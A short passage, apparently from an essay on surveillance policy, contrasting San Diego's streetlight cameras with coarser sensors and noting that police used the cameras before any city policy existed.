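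San Diego could have counted traffic with streetlight sensors too coarse to show a person, and no policy change could have turned those sensors into police cameras. They also couldn't have provided the evidence that cleared the man arrested for murder. The city could still have bought better cameras later, as it did in 2023, but that took a public vote and $12 million over five years. By contrast, the police started using the original cameras before the city had any policy for them.
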